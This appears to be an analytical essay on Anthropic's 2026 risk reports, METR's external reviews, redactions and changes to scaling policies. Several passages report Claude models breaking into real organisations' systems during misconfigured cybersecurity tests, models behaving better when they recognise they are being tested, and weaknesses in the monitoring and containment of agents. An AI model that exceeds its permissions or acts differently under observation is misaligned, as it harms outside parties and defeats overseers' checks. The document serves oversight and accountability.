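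Anthropic does not use the labels strictly either. In February's summary table, it rated two threats "very low but not negligible", one "very low" and one "low" with substantial uncertainty. Beneath the table, it wrote that risks were "low for each" of them. In one copy of the Claude Mythos 5 system card on its website, Anthropic writes that its overall assessment "remains that risk is very low". In another copy of the same passage, the wording is "remains that risk is low". "Very low" fits better with "remains", given the earlier ratings. Because the copies differ, anyone quoting the card should keep the one they quoted from.

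In practice, the "low" rating matters most because Anthropic used it to justify continuing to develop and deploy AI. In February the company reasoned that doing so passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because risks were low and staying in business let it do various beneficial things. It did not say in the summary what rating would fail the test.

### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, not because its argument now pointed to a higher risk. According to The Next Web, the report states that the arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision.

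In July, after similar trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three cases in which a model had broken into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built and misconfigured the tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was actually connected to the internet.

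How bad this was depends on what the models understood. In one case Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, but the evidence around it clearly pointed to the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing that. When researchers altered the transcript to make the truth plainer, the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models were always trying to solve the exercise. A model that breaks rules to finish its assigned task is less alarming than one with plans of its own, so the incidents weaken Claim 2 only a little. They weaken the claims about detection more, because Anthropic learned of the break-ins only when it reviewed old records.

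In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of February's report. When Anthropic rated the model's misalignment risk "very low", it did not know that a version of it had already broken into somebody's system.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but the result came after the August verdict, and Anthropic had still not assessed transcripts of another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

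Mowshowitz also points out that the overall risk had to be at least "low", whatever happened in the cybersecurity tests, because Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low" and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic's account of a cautious upward adjustment may well be sincere, but by its own claims "very low" could describe only the three kinds of risk in the formula.

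### Objections to the argument

Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests in which the models do badly at reasoning without a visible trace, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. But a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in these tests. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but expects that to become less likely.

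Some of the evidence that bears on Claim 1 is in section 5, some fifty pages or more after the claim. Reading a model's reasoning is informative only if training has not taught the model to make that reasoning look good, and Anthropic discloses in section 5 that its training had exposed the reasoning to grading pressure. It also discloses that a production training run had trained directly on misaligned behaviour, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. A reader who stops at the end of the misalignment section will think the evidence for Claim 1 is stronger than it is, though none of these disclosures refutes the claim.

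Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review called the section candid and largely faithful. It also called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, letting in some test material. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but published the section without fully addressing them. Claude's verdict on Claude carries little weight, but people can check the factual points it raised.

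Leaked test material also makes models more likely to recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic argues that such awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessment, but admits that it may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz replies that awareness matters most when a model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case the tests exist to catch, because such a model has the most reason to behave well under observation. He adds that misalignment classed as context-dependent rather than pervasive could depend on the context "not in a test", in which case it would be narrow in testing and general everywhere else.

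Anthropic also argues from experience that its new models are probably not severely misaligned, because earlier Claude models trained in similar ways did not turn out to be. The argument gets weaker with every large jump in ability. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in April Anthropic gave the argument "less overall weight" for Mythos Preview, because the gap from Opus 4.6 was so wide. In August the company acknowledged that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Model 2 raises the same problem on a smaller scale. It is about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress, but it scored 62.8 per cent against 50.3 for Mythos 5 on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on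 Model 2, although the verdict covers it.

Jumps in capability are also getting harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The admission is about automated research, but it also matters for the argument about misalignment, which relies in large part on what the models cannot yet do.

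Anthropic supports Claim 5, on prevention, partly by arguing that a model would need many attempts to do serious damage, that many of them would happen where the company monitors, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the rest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor catches one attempt in five. A single attempt would go unnoticed 80 per cent of the time, but the chance of twenty attempts all going unnoticed is only about 1 per cent, because 0.8 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.01.

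That argument is strong if each attempt has a separate chance of being detected. If nobody is monitoring the kind of activity involved, all twenty go undetected. Mowshowitz points to the tests that accidentally had internet access, which ran about 141,000 times before anybody noticed. The argument also works only for harm that staff can undo after catching it. For irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, Anthropic argues separately that it would detect and contain the attempt, which Mowshowitz finds unconvincing.

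Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are a sufficient basis for judging the risk. Anthropic has an argument against each, but it wrote the list and the answers together. Mowshowitz compares this to testing a system on questions it has already seen, because success on eight expected dangers is little evidence of safety from an unexpected ninth. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because any list could omit a danger. The sensible response is to allow for more error in the final rating, and Anthropic did allow for some.

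Despite his complaints, Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the right rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also give "low" as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR based solely on the internal version of the report. The objections cast more doubt on Anthropic's confidence in the steps of its argument than on its conclusion.

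### How February's weapons rating changed

A later report can also revise an earlier one. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of people using its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It cited its real-time classifiers and its manual vetting of the users it exempted from them. The August report changed the February rating to "low".

The reason was the eleven-month gap in the filters on contractors' conversations, from May 2025, when the safeguards came in, until April 2026. The contractors, supplied by outside vendors, talk to the models and judge their answers. The Next Web gives the report's figures as about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a warning.

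The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic writes that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people seeking to make known kinds of weapon. A footnote adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

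Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent in the period for harmful biological content, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either harmful or legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

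That conclusion is plausible, but the check was least thorough where Anthropic's footnote places the danger. If a malicious person would have taken a red-teaming job, any traces would be in the red-teaming transcripts, and staff read only 30 of those 378. Even if those 30 were a random sample and none was bad, about 35 of the 378 could still be bad, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Red-teamers also make dangerous requests as part of their normal work, so a malicious one is easy to overlook.

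Anthropic deserves credit for being candid about the gap, which outsiders had no way to discover. It described the gap, gave figures that others can use against the company, and changed a rating it had already published. It says it hopes other developers will look for the same fault. Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of risk reports, changed his mind because of disclosures like these.

The episode is much less reassuring about first verdicts. The February report's argument named sensible safeguards, and a careful reader could have found little wrong with it. But the argument wrongly assumed that the safeguards were running wherever people used the models, and a reader could not have discovered that error from the report. In Anthropic's words, the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Vetting exempted users by hand gave little protection because 50,000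 people were exempt by accident.

Those platforms had another gap. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the model's weights or customer data.

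Anthropic draws the same inference, writing that the classifier gap makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". A low rating in a new risk report is best read as meaning that the risk is low if the company knows where all its models are running and what they can reach. Twice in 2026, Anthropic turned out not to know this, and each discovery led to a higher rating.

### Harms outside the report

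The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A "low" rating for any of them leaves many other risks unrated.

Cyberattacks are the most surprising omission. System cards cover them, but they are not among the risk report's main threat models. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough by itself, but still thinks the report has to address them. The report also leaves out job losses. Its section on automated research covers power shifting within and between nations and people losing control of AI, although a model able to replace Anthropic's researchers could presumably replace many other workers. False information from chatbots is also left out. Anthropic said in February that catastrophic risks were not the only ones it considered important, and referred readers to its usage policy and other research.

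The misalignment section excludes honest mistakes, even those that cause great harm. It counts unintended harm that follows from a misaligned computation, but not equally large harm from incompetence. For example, an agent that carelessly set up many badly instructed copies of itself could cause great damage without any misaligned computation of its own, though the copies might then produce some. The report also rates only the models Anthropic had in July. It considers how those models might corrupt their successors, but does not rate the successors themselves.

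The break-ins during cybersecurity tests illustrate these limits. Four times, a Claude model entered a real system without permission, and Anthropic has notified the organisations affected. The risk report treats what happened to them only as evidence of how likely something far worse is.

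## What the public version leaves out and who reads the full one

Anthropic writes a full risk report and publishes a redacted copy. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), at least 200 employees and outside reviewers invited by the company can read the full text. Everyone else can read only the redacted copy, which may give them a different impression.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That qualification bears on whether the company had crossed its threshold for automated research. METR read the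 private version and suggested that calling the figure roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

### The rules on redaction

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allows Anthropic to redact a risk report for reasons including public safety, commercial confidentiality and privacy, but the company must disclose that each redaction exists. In the August report, Anthropic lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the parts of the policy it had changed since the previous report.

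The duty to disclose helps readers even when they learn nothing about the missing text, because they can see how much of an argument is missing and ask about a particular gap. But it covers only material that Anthropic wrote and then removed, not facts that never reached the draft. For example, when Anthropic wrote the February report, it had not yet discovered the eleven months without filters on contractors' conversations.

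In August, Anthropic redacted one incident entirely. Claude read the withheld account and gave a judgement on it, but the public could not check that judgement. The Next Web listed the incident among three things that would settle the questions it had raised about the report. Mowshowitz welcomed the report, presuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Anthropic did disclose that it had left this incident out, but readers cannot tell how bad it was.

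### When an external review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, and is "significantly redacted" in its public version. The reviewer reads a text with few or no redactions and publishes an assessment.

Requiring both conditions makes some sense. If Anthropic publishes nearly everything, any competent outsider can review the report without an invitation, and if the models are weak, a mistake in the report matters less. But if Anthropic redacts heavily and also maintains that its models are not yet highly capable, outsiders need the redacted evidence to check that claim, and the rule gives them no way to get it.

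Anthropic itself decides whether a report meets the conditions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, currently co-founder Sam McCandlish, interprets the policy and helps approve the report, so he has a say in whether his own report must be reviewed.

Anthropic let METR review the August report, although it had no duty to do so because it did not regard any model in the report as highly capable. The report due by mid-February could be the first for which such a review is required, depending on whether Anthropic thinks a particular model has crossed the threshold that it said in November it had met as a company.

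The LTBT can separately request an external review, even if the two conditions have not been met, and it must approve the reviewers. Its trustees receive the full report, so they are well placed to notice a redaction that hides something important. The trustees had not asked for a review when The Next Web covered the August report.

### METR's early reviews

METR's involvement began with the pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, its internal review and some sample data, and let METR interview staff. A reviewer who has both drafts can compare them and tell the public whether the redacted passages matter. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

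The following March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again accepted the risk rating of very low but not negligible. It assessed two versions, one dated 11 February and another received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. Publishing both is useful because readers can see what Anthropic was willing to change after being questioned. In the full review, METR (2026) says it saw five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR added its own evidence, including a measurement of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete in about half of its attempts.

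Later that month, according to METR, one of its employees finished a three-week exercise attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Reviewing a written argument can establish whether it is sound on paper, but attacking the monitoring tests one of the facts the argument relies on.

In May METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and was much less satisfied. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.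 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was to the argument itself, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. Anthropic showed METR its planned changes to the public text, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

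So METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was right but that Anthropic had not shown its reasoning well enough. METR's reason for agreeing also applies only to released models. Months of public use are some evidence that a released model lacks a capability, but they provide no such evidence for an internal model such as Model 2.

Testing a model from outside also has limits. In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, and said it would need more time, more tests and more information from the company to be more confident.

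### October 2026: low risk, for a reason that may not last

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's October review of the August report's misalignment section. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic began giving evaluators wider access, so the reviewers could not examine the systems the report described.

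They also worked under terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact any part of the text. It did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made some minor edits in response to the company's comments and that no conclusion changed while it was checking the review, but the public has to take their word for this.

They agreed with Anthropic's rating of "low" mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to give Claude good aims. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

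The difference between these reasons matters more than the shared rating. Good aims, or monitors that would catch a model, might also keep a more capable successor safe, but if a model is safe because it can't yet do serious damage, each advance in capability removes some of that protection. METR's reasons therefore apply to the models of July 2026 and provide little evidence about the safety of those of July 2027.

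The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A made-up example shows how this weakens a "low" rating. Suppose that before reading the report somebody thinks low and high risk equally likely, and that Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" verdict 95 per cent of the time if the risk were low. If they would also produce it 60 per cent of the time when the risk was high, the verdict should raise this person's confidence in low risk from 50 to only 61 per cent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60)). If that error rate were 5 per cent, the person's confidence should rise to 95 per cent. A reader of the public report has no good way to tell whether the true error rate is closer to 60 or 5 per cent.

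The public report leaves out examples from the internal version that led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In general, monitoring can fail because it does not cover an activity, because the monitor does not recognize a problem in what it sees, or because people find out too late to act. Anthropic has good reason not to publish a precise list of such weaknesses while they exist, since an attacker or a misaligned model could use it. But removing the examples made the public account more reassuring than the full one. METR's review partly corrected this, because readers could learn from it that the missing evidence made the monitoring look weaker.

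### November 2026: twice the pace, with most of the evidence redacted

For its next project, from 12 August to 29 October, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That comes to some 27 weeks of one person's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. METR used most of them to analyse the data.

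Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. The access included benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could start using them. METR did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

Part of METR's evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

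| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

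The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include. At 1.1 times there would be almost no acceleration to explain, while at 2.9 times Anthropic would be well past a doubling. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results might have been understated, making the later rise look too steep, or its models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

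METR therefore relied on other evidence for its estimate of "about twice", and the team was not unanimous. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, a subjective and very uncertain estimate, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Staff estimated in informal polls that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR understandably treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run.

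The public can see little of the evidence that would narrow the range. Under its terms with Anthropic, METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table was difficult to write because METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

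METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Even an honest summary is a poorer substitute for ambiguous evidence than for clear evidence, because other experts might interpret the evidence differently if they could see it. Brinsa quotes METR's acknowledgement that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

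Work of this kind does not always involve this much redaction. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. That report covered a different subject, and information about how to speed up AI research is probably more valuable to a rival than information about monitoring. Still, for a reader with time for only one paragraph of a review, the redaction statement is the best choice.

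In its companion review of the August risk report, published the same day, METR at least describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, they met the first condition for compulsory review when Anthropic published its August report, which did not acknowledge this. The practical harm was small, because METR was reviewing the report anyway. But the case shows the risk of letting a company judge for itself whether a rule has been triggered, since even the best-informed outsiders could not rule out that Anthropic had been too slow to acknowledge the crossing.

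### Evaluators inside the company

METR did much of this work before Anthropic formally announced a new arrangement. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so that they could verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

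*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the size of the team as six. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, which is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. But a company without a veto may still be able to redact, and the November assessment shows how much difference redactions can make.

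Access of this kind could catch errors that no reader of a risk report would find. For example, someone inside the company who can query its systems might notice that the filters on contractors' conversations are off. Such access has already had one accidental benefit, since Anthropic found the fourth break-in by a Claude model only because it was assembling transcripts for METR.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations. OpenAI has also let outsiders test its internal monitoring. In October, METR published the results of three weeks of testing by one of its own employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, which means that very small teams of outsiders have now found flaws in two companies' monitoring systems within weeks.

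### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The essay appeared in September, after Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is badly misleading and objects to METR's social ties, size, money and lack of authority.

The objection about social ties is based on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some AI lab staff also work. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside. Gyges argues that METR would not meet that standard, and proposes that it hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but disclosing a conflict doesn't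 remove it, and the proposal seems reasonable.

METR is also small, with about 35 employees by the figure Gyges cites, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people cannot watch a company of that size. They can take samples, follow up oddities and ask for records, as auditors do, but they have to choose what to leave unexamined. The team's size is easier to fix than the other problems. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, and Anthropic has begun to bring in other evaluators.

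Gyges points out that tokens are worth money, even if METR refuses payment, and also raises METR's links to Anthropic through donors. METR grew out of an organisation funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient also funded. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the RAND money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof, so that suspicion should count for little. The documented connections do show that METR and Anthropic belong to the same small circle of people and funders.

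The argument about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges notes that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond publication, but did not. METR's terms give it some protection, because it controls its methods and conclusions and can disclose redactions. If Anthropic hides something important, METR can say so publicly, but it cannot make Anthropic reveal the evidence, fix a fault or delay a model. METR has said in the past that it did not mean to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight, a more modest description of its role than Amodei's.

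METR's published work is mixed evidence of its independence. In all five rounds of review, from October 2025 to November 2026, it agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of the risk. Either low risk or a friendly reviewer could explain that agreement. METR's criticisms are better evidence, because an evaluator bent on protecting Anthropic would hardly have called the company's evidence inadequate in May and its report "far from adequate" in October, or pointed out in November that the public wording on acceleration was less informative than it could have been. Gyges wrote before the last two of these criticisms. They weaken the suggestion that METR cannot be candid about its friends, but they don't affect the argument about authority.

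### Publishing evidence so that others can judge the evaluator

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing because the science of losing control of AI is immature. Companies rarely make claims precise enough for anybody to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks outside investigators would do more good by producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

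She gives three reasons. Companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry can contribute if they have the evidence, and they have less to gain from going fast. Publishing an evaluator's evidence and methods also lets other researchers check its reasoning, so a company that hires a lenient evaluator is more likely to be found out. If METR investigated a company and published only a verdict, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had investigated well or gone easy on the company.

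Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying about what it saw. Cotra accepts that, but thinks they should not also have to rely on its judgement on difficult scientific questions. She cites METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face as an example of how close a report can come to meeting that standard. The write-up included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or the code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

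This is a better reply to Gyges than any assurance about METR's character, because it would work even if METR were biased, but it depends on the company's cooperation. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, and outsiders lost much of their ability to judge either METR or Anthropic. Cotra had allowed for some redaction of intellectual property, but an assessment missing most of its best evidence falls far short of her standard.

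### Are the reasons for secrecy good enough?

Of the reasons for withholding material, privacy is the easiest to accept and usually the easiest to work around. Employees speak more freely to reviewers if their names stay out of the published text, and contractors did not agree to have their conversations published. A company can nearly always protect both groups and still publish totals, as Anthropic did when it reported how many of the contractors' transcripts Claude had marked as high risk.

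The danger of misuse justifies withholding the details of a weapon, a way past a filter or a gap in monitoring. It is a much weaker reason for hiding that a problem exists, how long it lasted or how serious it was. It also weakens with time, because a fault is less useful to an attacker once the company has fixed it. Outsiders cannot judge whether the danger of misuse justified leaving the incident out of the August report, because they do not know what kind of incident it was.

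Competition is the most contested reason for redacting. Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish, in a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the information had commercial value and rivals could use it to speed up their own research. The public also has an interest in withholding such information, because if AI is already advancing too quickly, as Amodei maintains, publishing a way to do research twice as fast would make matters worse.

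But the same redaction also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, and nobody outside the company can tell which purpose decided a particular case. The argument is also in tension with Cotra's first reason for openness, since competitors cannot adopt good safety practices that they never hear about. A fair compromise would be to publish how much faster research is going, how uncertain that estimate is and what kinds of work AI now does, but not how to reproduce the gain. METR's headline figures fit that compromise. METR's redaction statement suggests that Anthropic withheld a good deal more than the compromise would require, although an outsider can't check whether a more open version was feasible.

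Every additional reader of secret material, including METR, adds some risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March, and in May had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it increased its security spending after what it called near-misses. This risk is a good reason to choose readers carefully, but it does not follow that the company under review should choose them all.

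On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the redactions in METR's assessment. Anthropic replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), refusing to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee is not a rival developer, and Anthropic could have offered it a confidential briefing or proposed another reader whom both sides trusted. White offered neither in the letter, but agreed that the findings are serious and that the committee is right to examine them.

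## How to find what changed between versions

Scaling policies are published in full, so anyone with two versions can work out what changed without the developer's help. Most readers instead rely on the developer's own account, which may be a changelog (a list of changes), a blog post, or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every change of wording). Zhu measured how much readers miss by relying on these accounts, using a method that one person can also use to compare two documents.

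### Comparing two versions by hand

1. Get both texts. Anthropic's policy page links to its past versions. If a developer has taken an old version down, try the Internet Archive, where Zhu found fourteen files. Save a dated copy of your own.
2. List the commitments in the older text. Include everything the company says it does, will do, aims to do or may do. Leave out descriptions of the risks and of other people's duties.
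3. Pair each commitment with the passage on the same subject in the newer text, wherever that passage now stands. If there is none, look in the company's other policy documents and in any section of mere recommendations.
4. Mark each commitment as kept, stronger, weaker, removed or moved. Then go through the newer text for additions.
5. Read the developer's account of the revision. For each change, ask whether someone who had read only the account would know that this commitment had changed in this direction.

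In the fourth step, only material changes count. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. New section numbers and rewording at the same strength don't count. Under Zhu's rules, dropping an item introduced by "including" is material, because the company is committed to each item named, but dropping one introduced by "for example" is not. Raising a capability threshold weakens a commitment, because a model must be more capable before the safeguards apply.

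Anthropic's July 2026 revision includes one change that is easy to find and one that is harder. In the easy one, the company used to share fully unredacted risk reports with all its regular-clearance staff, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic gives the old rule, the new rule and the reason in its changelog, so readers can learn of this weakening from the changelog alone.

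One change to the threshold for automated research is harder to find because Anthropic discusses the threshold at length in the July changelog without mentioning the change. In the April text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), one condition was that continued progress "could lead to even greater acceleration". In the July text, progress had to seem "likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, which is a harder condition to meet.

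A document's text can change even when its version number doesn't. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the label. Most of the differences were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had posted a new copy of version 1.1 that no longer covered models that match but do not surpass the most advanced ones.

### Zhu's study

Seven of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection had published at least two labelled versions, for a total of nineteen revisions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of these revisions and checked each change against the company's own account of what changed. Most of the other revisions had redlines, which by definition show every change.

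Zhu put each material change into one of three groups. It is announced if a reader of the company's account would learn of the change and its direction. It is partly announced if the company mentions the commitment, or a specific class of commitments, but not how it changed. It is silent if the company doesn't mention even the class. If a revision has *M* material changes, of which *P* are partly announced and *S* are silent, then

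strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

A vague mention counts as disclosure in the lenient rate but not in the strict rate. The difference between the two rates, *P* / *M*, is the share of changes that the company mentioned only vaguely.

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its scaling policy between version 2.2 and version 3.0, released in February 2026, the most of any revision in the study. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as unannounced, which gives 58 of 86, or 67 per cent. The lenient rate counts only the changes Anthropic did not mention, which gives 27 of 86, or 31 per cent.

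In one silent change, Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits to its Frontier Compliance Framework, in more general wording, without telling readers of the announcement where they had gone. One partly announced change concerns the timing of full assessments. Version 2.2 called for one after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model, or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic announced a new schedule of one risk report every three to six months, but didn't mention that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

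Even the strict reading is fairly generous. Version 3.0 removed the sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights", which was in version 2.2. Zhu counted this removal as announced because Anthropic had explained that it was replacing its unilateral commitments with more realistic ones. A reader of that explanation would know that Anthropic had dropped some firm commitments, but would probably not have guessed that this was one of them.

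The table gives the results for the eight traced revisions that came with an account.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
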